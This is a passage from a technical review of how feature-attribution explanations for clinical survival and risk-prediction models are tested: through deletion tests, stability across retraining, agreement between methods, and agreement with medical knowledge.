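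Researchers could simulate the lactate problem in the same way. A patient's illness would determine both her lactate level and how worried the staff are, and their worry would determine how many tests she gets. After training a network on these records, researchers could change the level and the count separately to see which one affects the prediction, then check whether SurvSHAP(t) or DynSHAP attributes the prediction to the right one. They could also vary the correlation between the level and the count to find the point at which the explanation starts to identify the wrong feature.

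## Deletion tests on real hospital records

Real patients' outcomes don't follow a known formula that an explanation could be checked against, so researchers test the explanation against the network itself. If lactate ranks first in an explanation, deleting the lactate value should change the prediction more than deleting a low-ranked value. Much of this testing used networks that predict yes/no outcomes, such as death in hospital, and little used survival networks.

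### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing models, defined the two measures that most of these studies use. Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability after deleting the highest-ranked features from the full record. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other features instead. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

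In an invented example, a network gives a patient a 70% risk of death, and an explanation ranks her four recorded values in the order lactate, blood pressure, age and sodium.

| Top-ranked features | Risk without them | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 50% | 0.20 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Lactate, blood pressure | 30% | 0.40 | 62% | 0.08 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, age | 22% | 0.48 | 69% | 0.01 |

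The predicted risk falls with each deletion. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original prediction, here (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.36. Ranking the four features in the opposite order would give an AOPC of only 0.15.

AOPC is useful only for comparing explanations of the same network with each other and with a random ranking, because even the best possible explanation will score low if the network's output hardly changes with any single feature. The score also depends only on the order of the features, so an explanation that made lactate's attribution ten times too large would still get 0.36.

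Deletion is only one of several measures of faithfulness in use, and as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, they are not equivalent.

### What replaces a deleted value

A network with an input for lactate needs some number there, so "deleting" the lactate means replacing it with zero, the average, or another patient's value. If a network reads the record as a list of events, the tester can remove the entry altogether, but even then the absence of the test gives the network information.

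The choice of replacement value can reverse the result of a deletion test even in the simplest model. Suppose the log-hazard is 0.1 × age + 1 × lactate, and the patient is 70 years old with a lactate of 3. Replacing each value with zero lowers the log-hazard by 7 for age and 3 for lactate, so an explanation that ranks age first scores best. Replacing each value with that of the average patient, aged 65 with a lactate of 1, lowers it by 0.5 for age and 2 for lactate, so an explanation that ranks lactate first scores best.

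Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models the best attribution method depends on how the test replaces deleted features. When the test sets them to zero, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients produce the best possible order. When it adds random noise to them instead, the plain gradient does. Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the choice of replacement. Replacements that removed more information also produced less realistic images, and none of the existing ones they tried did well on both.

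The problem also occurs in medical imaging. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the same two methods always did best in the deletion test, but which of the two came first depended on what replaced the deleted parts of the scan.

Sufficiency is probably more affected by this than comprehensiveness, because keeping only a tenth of a record means filling in the other nine tenths with made-up values. Picard and colleagues found a similar problem with a test that starts from an empty image and adds back the highest-ranked pixels. The test's rankings were stable, but 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data.

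### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues ran deletion tests on MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Their networks predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. These are classification tasks, so the networks output no survival curves and the data contain no censoring.

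For each task they trained three networks: StageNet, which reads a patient's history in order; a Transformer, which relies on attention; and StageNet with an added attention layer. This made nine pairings of task and network. They explained predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and scored each explanation method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

Three of the six methods are new here. DeepLIFT compares a patient with a reference, as Integrated Gradients does, but passes the differences back through the network in one step. GIM adjusts the gradients to suit the attention layers of language models. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, so it works only for the six pairings that use attention.

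| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than the random ranking in three of nine pairings. DeepLIFT did so only on networks with attention. These counts do not measure how much better or worse each method did, and the nine pairings are not independent because they all use the same database.

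Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME because they estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take about 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. This is a fair objection for an audit of a whole hospital population, but 300 hours comes to about eight seconds per patient, which is fast enough for a doctor with a question about one patient. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

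Fan and colleagues do not state what replaced a deleted value. They released their code in PyHealth, a software library for health records, which sets deleted features to zero by default and offers the mean or added noise as alternatives. In the PyHealth code, the default comprehensiveness score averages over deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the features. If Fan and colleagues kept the zeros and also started Integrated Gradients from zero, the test favoured that method, at least to the extent that the networks behaved like linear models. GIM's results are consistent with such a bias. It came first only on a network without attention, where it practically reduces to Gradient×Input, which zeros also favour. Repeating the test with a different replacement would show whether the zeros affected the ranking.

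### Deletion on survival networks

Anokhina and colleagues ran a deletion test on two survival networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. They used simulated patients and two clinical data sets, neither of which is a plain hospital record. One comes from a Mayo Clinic trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, between 1974 and 1984. They made the other, which has 500 patients and 98 features, by sampling from the anonymised data of real patients. Its features are mostly yes/no entries for diagnoses and drugs, and the event is developing multiple sclerosis.

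They first grouped correlated cells of the patient's history, so that a deleted bilirubin value could not be inferred from a neighbouring cell. They then deleted the groups in order of total attribution, by replacing their values with those of reference patients, and measured how much the prediction changed on average. A larger change indicates a better attribution.

| Ranking used | Liver disease, DySurv | Liver disease, Dynamic-DeepHit | Multiple sclerosis, DySurv | Multiple sclerosis, Dynamic-DeepHit | Simulated, DySurv | Simulated, Dynamic-DeepHit |
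|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal DynSHAP | 0.0262 | 0.0674 | 0.0094 | 0.0034 | 0.0213 | 0.0357 |
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0247 | 0.0674 | 0.0079 | 0.0039 | 0.0213 | 0.0289 |
| Landmark SHAP | 0.0213 | 0.0578 | 0.0068 | 0.0036 | 0.0206 | 0.0326 |
| Random | 0.0151 | 0.0378 | 0.0097 | 0.0029 | 0.0104 | 0.0219 |

On the liver patients, both versions of DynSHAP clearly outperformed a random deletion order. On the multiple sclerosis data, random deletion changed DySurv's predictions as much as deleting in the order of the best ranking did. Anokhina and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of the data. That is plausible, because most entries record the absence of a diagnosis, and replacing one patient's absent diagnosis with another's changes nothing.

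For DySurv, Temporal DynSHAP had half the error of marginal DynSHAP when the true attributions were known, but it did no better in any of the three deletion tests. Anokhina and colleagues explain that the test favours methods that fill in values the same way it does. Both marginal DynSHAP and the test replace values with those of reference patients.

In the earlier creatinine example, conditional attribution gave 0.4 to urea, although the network did not use it. If the network also used sodium, with an attribution of 0.3, the conditional ranking would put urea ahead of sodium. Replacing the patient's urea with another patient's would not change the prediction, so the ranking would score worse on the deletion test. This penalty is appropriate if the aim is to describe the network. Grouping correlated cells reduces the penalty but may not remove it.

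A method can do well in the deletion test while some of its attributions are badly wrong, because the test depends only on the order of the groups, not on the size of the attributions. On the simulated patients, Landmark SHAP's attributions for Dynamic-DeepHit were further from the truth than Temporal DynSHAP's. By root mean squared error, though not by mean absolute error, they were also further from it than random noise. Yet Landmark SHAP beat both Temporal DynSHAP and random deletion in the deletion test on the same patients and network.

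### Faithfulness and organ failure scores side by side

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, scored the same attributions for both their effect on the network and their agreement with medical knowledge. They used the first 48 hours of 46,140 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and 28,626 from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital. Five networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days, which are again yes/no outcomes.

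The paper's own method, TI-SAE, is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 1,280. Each entry stands for up to three variables, such as creatinine, urea and urine output, within certain time windows. A separate selector then picks the entries that matter most for one patient's prediction.

Yeo and colleagues tested each explanation by replacing a measurement with the patient's own nearest value of the same variable, removing it, or replacing it with the median of all patients. They treat the nearest-value method as the main one because it gives the most realistic records. But if a patient's lactate stays at 4 for six hours, replacing one reading with the next changes nothing, so the test cannot show how heavily the network relies on lactate.

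The plausibility score measures how well the attributions agree with SOFA, which doctors use to grade the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. For example, a creatinine just above 1.2 mg/dL scores 1, and one above 5.0 scores 4. The plausibility score is the probability that a randomly chosen measurement with a SOFA score above zero gets a larger attribution than one with a SOFA score of zero. Random attributions would score about 0.5.

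The table shows the best method for each network and criterion. TSR rescales gradients separately for times and variables, WinIT removes a variable over a window of time, and DynaMask learns a mask to find the values that matter most to the prediction.

| Network | Deletion: nearest value | Deletion: measurement removed | Deletion: median value | Agreement with SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | TI-SAE | TI-SAE | Integrated Gradients | TI-SAE |
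| Pretrained transformer | TI-SAE | TI-SAE | Integrated Gradients | WinIT |
| HyMaTE | TI-SAE | Attention | TI-SAE | TSR |
| BAT | TI-SAE | TSR | TSR | TSR |
| STraTS | TSR | DynaMask | Integrated Gradients | WinIT |

The methods rank differently on faithfulness and plausibility. With the nearest-value replacement, the most faithful method was also the most plausible on only one of five networks. On the pretrained transformer, WinIT agreed best with SOFA (0.611), but its AOPC of 0.030 was less than half of TI-SAE's 0.076. The two rankings are still positively correlated, partly because TimeSHAP did badly on both criteria. Across the seven methods in the main results, the rank correlation ranges from about 0.35 on STraTS to 0.81 on HyMaTE.

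DynaMask on STraTS shows the sharpest mismatch between deletion results and agreement with SOFA. When the test removed measurements, its AOPC was 0.252, compared with 0.100 for the next best method, but its agreement with SOFA was 0.494, no better than guessing. The paper's main results give its score with nearest-value replacement as 0.034, but the detailed results for the six combinations of task and database average about 0.09. If the detailed results are right, DynaMask was the most faithful method on STraTS by that measure too.

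TI-SAE led on four networks, two or one, depending on which value replaced the deleted entries. When that value was the median, Integrated Gradients led on three networks, as the argument of Anokhina and colleagues would predict, because its starting point was also the median. Yeo and colleagues had tried both zero and the median as starting points and kept the median because it scored better. TI-SAE also has an advantage, because its selector learns to pick entries whose removal changes the prediction and which can reproduce the prediction by themselves. This is close to training it on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it doesn't fully explain TI-SAE's results, since the same selector had an AOPC of only 0.038 without the dictionary, against 0.149 with it.

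### Choosing the more plausible version

Some of the agreement between the two scores comes from how Yeo and colleagues set up TI-SAE, which reads the activations of one layer of the network. They chose the third layer from the end because, with the fourth, agreement with SOFA fell almost to chance on several tasks. For the pretrained transformer's mortality predictions on MIMIC-III, this choice reduced the measured faithfulness (AOPC) by more than half, from 0.216 to 0.091.

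Experiments that removed parts of TI-SAE support the same conclusion. The method encourages each dictionary entry to use variables from one organ system. Without this constraint, the AOPC rose from 0.149 to 0.184, while the share of entries with at least two variables from the same system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. The constraint makes the entries easier for doctors to read but the explanation somewhat less faithful.

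An ordinary sparse autoencoder without this medical structure, combined with a modified selector, explained the same network's mortality predictions with a comprehensiveness (AOPC) of 0.155, practically the same as TI-SAE's. TI-SAE had better sufficiency with the top 10% of the record kept, at −0.004 against 0.041, and agreed more closely with SOFA, at 0.756 against 0.568. A reader who judged by medical plausibility would therefore prefer TI-SAE, but would not learn that the two explanations do about equally well when their top-ranked values are deleted.

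Yeo and colleagues describe agreement with SOFA as necessary but not sufficient for clinical plausibility, but even "necessary" seems too strong. In one example, the network predicts a 1.6% risk of death for a patient, and the explanation lists his normal responses to speech, normal platelets and adequate urine output. A doctor would find this sensible, but these all score zero on SOFA, so they lower the explanation's agreement score. SOFA also doesn't include lactate. On the transformer's length-of-stay predictions, TI-SAE's agreement with SOFA was 0.699 on MIMIC-III but 0.312, far below chance, on MIMIC-IV, although its AOPC was similar on both (0.041 and 0.032).

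### What the clinicians rated

A language model wrote a label, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria", for each commonly used dictionary entry, based on the entry's variables and example patients. Four hospital specialists with at least ten years' experience rated 30 of these labels from 1 to 5, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. The specialists saw the same information as the language model, so their ratings show that the labels fit the entries, but not whether the network relied on those entries for a prediction.

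The same clinicians then compared two short texts about each of 50 patients. A language model had written one from TI-SAE's output and the other from Integrated Gradients' output. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the TI-SAE text for its clinical concepts in 39 cases and the Integrated Gradients text in 4, with 7 ties. For usefulness in deciding what to do next, they preferred the TI-SAE text in 23 cases and the Integrated Gradients text in 9, with 18 ties.

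The vote on faithfulness was 4 to 4, with 42 ties. Faithfulness here meant that the text accurately conveyed the analysis behind it, not that the analysis described the network. The clinicians' agreement on individual patients was close to chance for concepts and faithfulness, and not much better for usefulness.

The preference for TI-SAE is probably due in large part to its labels. In a parallel comparison with another language model as the judge, the TI-SAE texts won on concepts by 33 to 15. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels but kept the variables, time windows and weights, the result was 24 to 23.

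## Whether the explanation survives retraining and a change of method

A deletion test checks one explanation against one network. Researchers can also keep the same patients, change the random seed used for training, the type of model or the explanation method, and see how much of the explanation stays the same. If creatinine ranks first in one run and urea in the next, either the network has changed or the method has produced an error, and researchers cannot tell which from repetition alone.

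### Measuring agreement

Practitioners who took part in the research for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) said that two explanations disagree if they name different top features, put them in a different order or give them opposite signs. The paper turns these intuitions into six measures. In an invented example, two methods explain the same prediction for one patient:

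| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.30 | +0.31 |
| Age | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Creatinine | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Blood pressure | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Urea | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| Sodium | +0.02 | −0.01 |

The top three features are lactate, age and creatinine for method 1, and lactate, urea and age for method 2. The measures then give:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
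| Feature agreement | 2 of the top 3 in common | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | 1 of the top 3 in the same place | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 2 of the top 3 in common with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1 of the top 3 with the same place and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation, all features | 1 − 6 · 14 / (6 · 35) | 0.60 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 11 of 15 pairs in the same order | 0.73 |

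In the rank correlation, 14 is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks of each feature. Many studies also use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5.

The scores for the same pair of explanations range from 0.33 to 0.73, so an agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and what score to expect by chance. Two random orderings of six features share half of their top three on average, so the 0.67 here is not much above chance, though it would be far above it with 50 features.

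The choice of measure can even reverse a conclusion about which model's explanations are more stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a non-medical study, compared the SHAP rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of training runs. Across all 47 features, a linear model was the most stable, with a rank correlation of 0.917. The tree-based models reached only 0.76 to 0.79 because their many unimportant features changed places between runs. In the top five, the tree-based models were the most stable, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80. The neural network scored 0.38, which means that two runs typically shared two or three of their five leading features.

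### Training the same network again

Training a network starts from random weights and usually goes through the patients in random order, so two runs on the same records produce different networks. When many models fit the data well, it is unclear which to interpret. The statistician Leo Breiman called this ambiguity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He suggested combining the models, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that the same problem may remain, since many different combinations may also fit well.

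Retraining can change feature rankings greatly in clinical data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared the members of an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. By SHAP, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one member but ranked last in some of the others.

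Caraker and colleagues, whose theorem concerns such reversals, also propose a test of whether a ranking of two features is worth reporting. It involves training at least five models, measuring the gap between the two features' importance in each, and dividing the mean gap by its standard error. If creatinine beats urea by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, a single run puts urea first about a third of the time, assuming normally distributed gaps. With five models the ratio is 0.02 / (0.05 / √5), or 0.9, well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the order is not established. Their formula for the number of models needed, 2.71 · (0.05 / 0.02)², gives 17. An average over 17 runs would still have the wrong order about 5% of the time.

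Averaging explanations across retrained networks can also hide that some rely on creatinine and others on urea. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of models that predict from gene activity, therefore recommends checking whether the explanations form a single cluster before summarising their spread. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports each feature's importance as a distribution over all the models that fit nearly equally well. It repeats this on resampled data because importance measured over one such set of models can change when the data change slightly.

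### How a network computes attention weights

Attention weights need no separate explanation method, so they look like the natural thing to compare between runs. Dynamic-DeepHit computes them in four steps, which *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (2023) sets out for a network of this type:

1. A recurrent network reads the visits in order. After each visit it holds a list of numbers, called its state, that summarises the record so far.
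2. A small additional network takes the state after each earlier visit, together with the newest measurements, and outputs one score for that visit.
3. A softmax function turns the scores into weights, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The network averages the earlier states with these weights and passes the average on, along with the newest measurements, to the layers that predict the events.

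The attention weights are positive, add up to 1 and are used in the prediction, so a weight of 0.67 is easily read as "two thirds of the reason". Medical researchers adopted this reading early. The network RETAIN has one set of weights for visits and another for diagnosis and drug codes, and *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* calls it the first work that could show why a model made a particular prediction. *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis* (2023) likewise describes the attention in Dynamic-DeepHit as a way to identify which past measurements mattered.

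The four steps give several reasons to doubt that a weight measures a visit's importance. The state after the third visit also contains information from the first two, so a large weight on it doesn't mean that the blood tests from that day were important. The newest measurements get no weight, although the prediction layers receive them directly. A weight has no sign, so it cannot show whether a visit raised or lowered the risk. A visit's contribution also depends on its state, because the network multiplies the state by the weight. A weight of 0.7 on a state that moves the risk score by 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a weight of 0.1 on a state that moves it by 2 contributes 0.2.

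### A thousand variants of one network

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained the same attention-based recurrent network 1,000 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were classifiers, not survival models, and used clinical time series to predict death or group patients by severity. For the same patient, attention scores differed significantly across the networks, which did not consistently attend to the same feature at the same time. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is an unreliable explanation for clinical decisions based on such data.

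A thousand runs are far more than most studies of this kind attempt, and the result rules out the common practice of reading attention weights as facts about the patient. A model might put a high weight on the potassium value from hour 12, but the same model trained with another random seed would probably give a different value the high weight. Yadav and Subbian also treat this inconsistency as evidence against faithfulness, but that doesn't follow, because each variant's weights might correctly describe which inputs that variant used.

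How much variation is normal also depends on the data. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) trained eight networks with different seeds on each of several text collections. The attention weights hardly changed between seeds on film reviews, but on hospital notes, where the task was to recognise diabetes, they were fairly arbitrary for patients without the disease. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found the largest differences on the diabetes data, and reduced them by averaging the network's parameters from different stages of training. One possible reason is that no particular words in a note show that a patient does not have diabetes, so there are no obvious words for the attention to focus on. If so, explanations for low-risk patients would be the least stable, which matters for survival models because these patients are often the majority.

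These results are compatible with the deletion tests of Fan and colleagues, in which attention weighted by gradients did better than most other methods. Those tests used a different quantity, the attention weight multiplied by its gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction depends on the weight, so a large weight that hardly affects the output gets a score near zero. The tests also compared each explanation only with the network it came from, not with another training run. All of Yadav and Subbian's variants could therefore pass a deletion test with their own gradient-weighted attention and still highlight different hours for the same patient.

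### Four explanations of one heart-attack patient

Changing the type of model can alter an explanation even more than changing the seed. In *Survival prediction modelling in patients with acute ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to data from 893 patients treated for a severe kind of heart attack at a hospital in Kunming, China. Neither model is a neural network, but SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME work in the same way on any model. Both models used the same eleven features, and the C-index was 0.941 for the forest and 0.771 for the Cox model. However, Shi and colleagues describe no separate test set, and a forest can fit its training data almost perfectly.

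They explain the predictions for patient 204 in detail. This patient had a GRACE score of 181, close to the median of 182 among those who died. (GRACE combines eight measurements into a risk score for patients with heart attacks and similar emergencies.) The diastolic blood pressure was 51, against an average of 81. On the other hand, the patient was in Killip class I, meaning no signs of heart failure, did not have hyperlipidaemia (raised blood fats), and had a low level of myoglobin, a protein that damaged muscle releases. The features that Shi and colleagues single out are these:

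| Model | SurvSHAP(t) | SurvLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | No hyperlipidaemia raises survival | Globulin raises it, GRACE score lowers it |
| Random survival forest | Myoglobin raises survival | Blood pressure and globulin raise it, Killip class and GRACE score lower it |

The difference between the rows may be real, because the two models can use the same record in different ways. Myoglobin makes sense for the forest because the patient's value of 52 is below even the survivors' lower quartile.

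The survival advantage that SurvSHAP(t) attributes to not having hyperlipidaemia is stranger. Of the 304 patients with the condition, 13 died (4%), compared with 69 of the 589 without it (12%). For the attribution to be right, the Cox coefficient must have the opposite sign to this raw comparison. That can happen when a model holds ten other features fixed, but a mistake in the coding or in reading the plot is also possible, and checking the coefficient would settle it. Few doctors would think to check, because the attribution fits their view that high blood fats endanger the heart.

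The SurvLIME column has a different problem. Killip class I appears to lower this patient's survival, although it is the best of the four classes, and an unusually low blood pressure appears to raise it. A likely cause is that each coefficient is multiplied by the patient's value. If higher classes are worse, the coefficient for Killip class is harmful, and multiplying it by 1 still gives a harmful effect, even though every other class would be worse. For the Cox model at least, the values can be checked, because each feature's correct contribution to the log-hazard is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average.

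Shi and colleagues suggest that clinicians use such explanations to draw up individual treatment plans. Patient 204's plan would then depend on which model and explanation method the hospital had installed.

Explanations also differ between survival models for repeated measurements. Nguyen and Guilloux explained three such models on the records of breast cancer patients, where all three had similar, moderate predictive performance. CoxSig and Dynamic-DeepHit relied mainly on two tumour markers in the blood. DySurv relied mostly on one of these markers, with the remaining importance spread over fixed features such as age and tumour stage. CoxSig emphasised early and recent measurements, Dynamic-DeepHit recent ones, and DySurv gave all periods similar importance. The models' explanations also differed for liver patients from the Mayo Clinic. Explaining the median remaining survival time instead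 of the restricted survival time changed the explanations little, and less than changing the model did.

### One model, several methods

If two explanation methods disagree about the same trained model, the disagreement cannot come from training, but it may still have a harmless cause. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Tomasson and Westerkull, 2026), compared a Cox model with a DeepSurv-type network on patients with lymphoma. The two predicted almost equally well on the 836 test patients, with C-indices of 0.762 and 0.768. For the Cox model, the coefficients and the SHAP values both put the type of lymphoma at the top, but they ordered the features differently.

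Coefficients and mean absolute Shapley values should be expected to rank some features differently, because a coefficient ignores how common a feature is. Suppose a rare subtype affects 1% of patients and has a coefficient of 1.5, and a common subtype affects 40% and has a coefficient of 0.4. On the log-hazard scale, the mean absolute Shapley value of an independent yes/no feature is 2p(1 − p) times the size of its coefficient, where p is the share of patients who have it. This gives 0.03 for the rare subtype and 0.19 for the common one, reversing their order. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but the coefficients apply to a patient with the subtype and the Shapley values to the whole group.

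For the network, SHAP and Integrated Gradients largely agreed, and both ranked age at diagnosis and an aggressive lymphoma subtype highest. Tomasson and Westerkull take this as a sign that the patterns reflect meaningful model behaviour, since the two methods rest on fundamentally different principles. The methods are more alike than this suggests, because both divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the input features, and they give identical answers for a linear model when the baseline is the average patient. A network that barely improves on a Cox model may well be nearly linear, in which case the agreement mainly confirms its near-linearity.

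On PET scans, which show where tissue uses a lot of sugar, Integrated Gradients and a related method, Grad-CAM, highlighted the bright regions. Covering parts of the scan with zeros and measuring the change in risk highlighted much broader areas that did not match those regions. Integrated Gradients started from an all-zero image, so a dark pixel could receive only a tiny attribution, however much the network relied on it. Its agreement with the bright regions is therefore partly a result of that starting image.

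Even two versions of the same method can assign different importance to the same visits. Anokhina and colleagues explained Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions for the liver patients with both versions of DynSHAP. The marginal version attributed almost everything to the last visit, while the temporal version attributed more to earlier ones. Both can be right, because the temporal version, like any conditional method, also credits earlier values that merely predict the latest one. The two versions tied in the deletion test on these patients, but the test could hardly have distinguished them, because successive values of one blood marker probably fall into the same group of cells, which the test deletes together.

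Researchers also use disagreement between methods to judge which features matter in the data, before they have a model to explain. In *Feature Selection and Model Optimization for Survival Prediction*, Bata, Ghanem and Nagy (2025) applied nine feature selection methods to the records of 14,921 patients with type 2 diabetes to predict who would develop angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Of the about 142 features on the nine final lists, one appeared on all nine and 52 on only one. Yet most of the lists led to similar C-indices, around 0.83 to 0.85 for the better models.

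The Jaccard similarities between the lists ranged widely and need careful interpretation because the lists had different lengths. The highest, 0.72, was between the random survival forest's list of 60 features and the 50 from Boruta, which also judges features by their importance in a model. The two lists shared 46 features. The mRMR method, which avoids redundant features, never scored above 0.16, partly because its list had only eight entries. Five of those eight were on the 28-feature list that gave this score. Bata and colleagues regard features selected by several methods as robust. However, methods of the same family tend to select similar features, so agreement among three tree-based methods is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

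### Stable and wrong, unstable and right

An explanation method that ignored the network altogether would be perfectly stable. If it ranked the features by their correlation with death in the hospital's records, every retrained network would get the same list and all the agreement scores would be 1. A serious method could also be stable and wrong. In the lactate example, a thousand retrained networks might all rely on the number of lactate tests while the method attributes their predictions to the lactate level every time.

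Training can also produce agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement part of the training objective. The resulting network may be easier to explain, or the methods may now make the same mistakes on it, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

An explanation that changes each time a network is retrained can still be right every time, if one network uses creatinine and the next uses urea. To check this, a researcher can first run the method twice on the same network, where any difference must come from the method's own random sampling. The researcher can then train several networks and use deletion to test each one's explanation on its own network and on the others. If the creatinine explanation does well on the first network and badly on the second, and the urea explanation does the reverse, the networks differ and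 the method has described them correctly. If each explanation does equally well on both networks, the difference between the explanations is weak evidence that the networks differ.

Even a correct explanation is a nuisance if it changes whenever the hospital retrains its model. The explanation might name creatinine as the main reason for a patient's risk in March and urea in April, although the blood results and the predicted risk are the same. Adding together the attributions of correlated features helps. If one network attributes 0.5 to creatinine and nothing to urea, and another does the reverse, both attribute 0.5 to "kidney values". The sum hides which feature the network used, which may not matter to a doctor in the case of creatinine and urea. But grouping the lactate level with the number of lactate tests would give an equally stable explanation while hiding that the network was responding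 to the staff's worry, reflected in the number of tests, rather than to the patient's lactate level.

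## Studies that compare explanations with medical knowledge

Researchers who build a survival model for one disease often test its explanations by ranking the features, usually by SHAP, and comparing the ranking with medical knowledge, rather than by deleting features or retraining the model. Some compare the ranking with published findings, and others ask physicians about it. A few explain several models of the same patients and check whether the known clinical markers are important in all of them.

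| Patients | Model | Method | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteosarcoma, 895 | Transformer survival network | SHAP | Earlier studies | Age, lung metastasis and surgery rank highest, as expected |
| Rectal cancer, 1,411 | DeepSurv | SHAP | Earlier studies | Top four are a tumour marker, age, sex and marital status |
| Bowel cancer spread to the liver, 350 | Cox model, DeepSurv | SHAP | Known risk factors | Same top four in both models |
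| Very small newborns, 958 | DeepSurv | SHAP | Researchers' own reading | Clotting failure ranks high but can develop after admission |
| Cardiac arrest in hospital, 402 | Network for death within 30 days | SHAP | Eight physicians' ratings | Top five diagnoses agree, the sixth does not |
| Five chronic diseases, 13,804 to 54,654 each | Random survival forest | SHAP | Three physicians' review | Physicians "largely agreed" |
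| Primary biliary cirrhosis, 312 | Dynamic-DeepHit, DySurv | DynSHAP | Earlier studies | Known markers rank highest, but their timing depends on the version of the method |
| Primary biliary cirrhosis, the same 312 | CoxSig, Dynamic-DeepHit, DySurv | DynSurvX | Earlier studies | Blood markers lead in two models, age in CoxSig |
| Breast cancer, 3,253 | CoxSig, Dynamic-DeepHit, DySurv | DynSurvX | Known tumour markers | Similar accuracy, different explanations |

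Only Anokhina and colleagues, who developed DynSHAP, ran a deletion test on clinical data. Nguyen and Guilloux compared DynSurvX with a known formula on simulated patients. The other six studies report no test of whether the top-ranked features drove the model's predictions.

### Which features researchers compare with the literature

Zhu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *DeepOSSA*, claim most strongly that their explanations match the medical literature. They trained a transformer-based survival network on 895 patients with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, from the US cancer registry SEER. Its area under the curve was 0.806, slightly better than the 0.795 of DeepSurv, which served only as a comparison. They computed SHAP values for 268 test patients, using 50 reference patients. Age had the highest mean absolute SHAP value (0.892), followed by lung metastasis (0.625) and surgery (0.612). The directions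 of the effects also made sense. On average, lung metastasis raised a patient's risk score by 1.45, surgery lowered it by 0.48, and not having surgery raised it by 0.86.

Zhu and colleagues call this agreement in direction "strong evidence" that the network learned medically grounded rules, and they conclude that it does not rely on spurious features. But two of the studies they cite in support present scoring charts that other researchers built from the same registry. If the registry records treatment or staging badly, the errors will affect both the charts and the network.

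Their third source, the international trial EURAMOS-1, is independent. In that trial, lung metastasis had a hazard ratio of 2.42, which is consistent with the network, but age, which the network ranks first, had no significant effect. Zhu and colleagues explain that the trial enrolled only patients up to the age of 40, whereas the registry includes older people. They are probably right, but they counted the match on metastasis as support for the network and attributed the mismatch on age to the trial's patients, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the network.

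The medical literature also doesn't cover some of the network's inputs. The tumour's stage was unknown for 41% of the patients and its size for 40%, and the network received "unknown" as a separate category. A missing stage may reflect where a patient was treated or how ill she was on arrival, so readers can't use studies of how stage affects survival to judge whether an attribution to "stage unknown" is reasonable.

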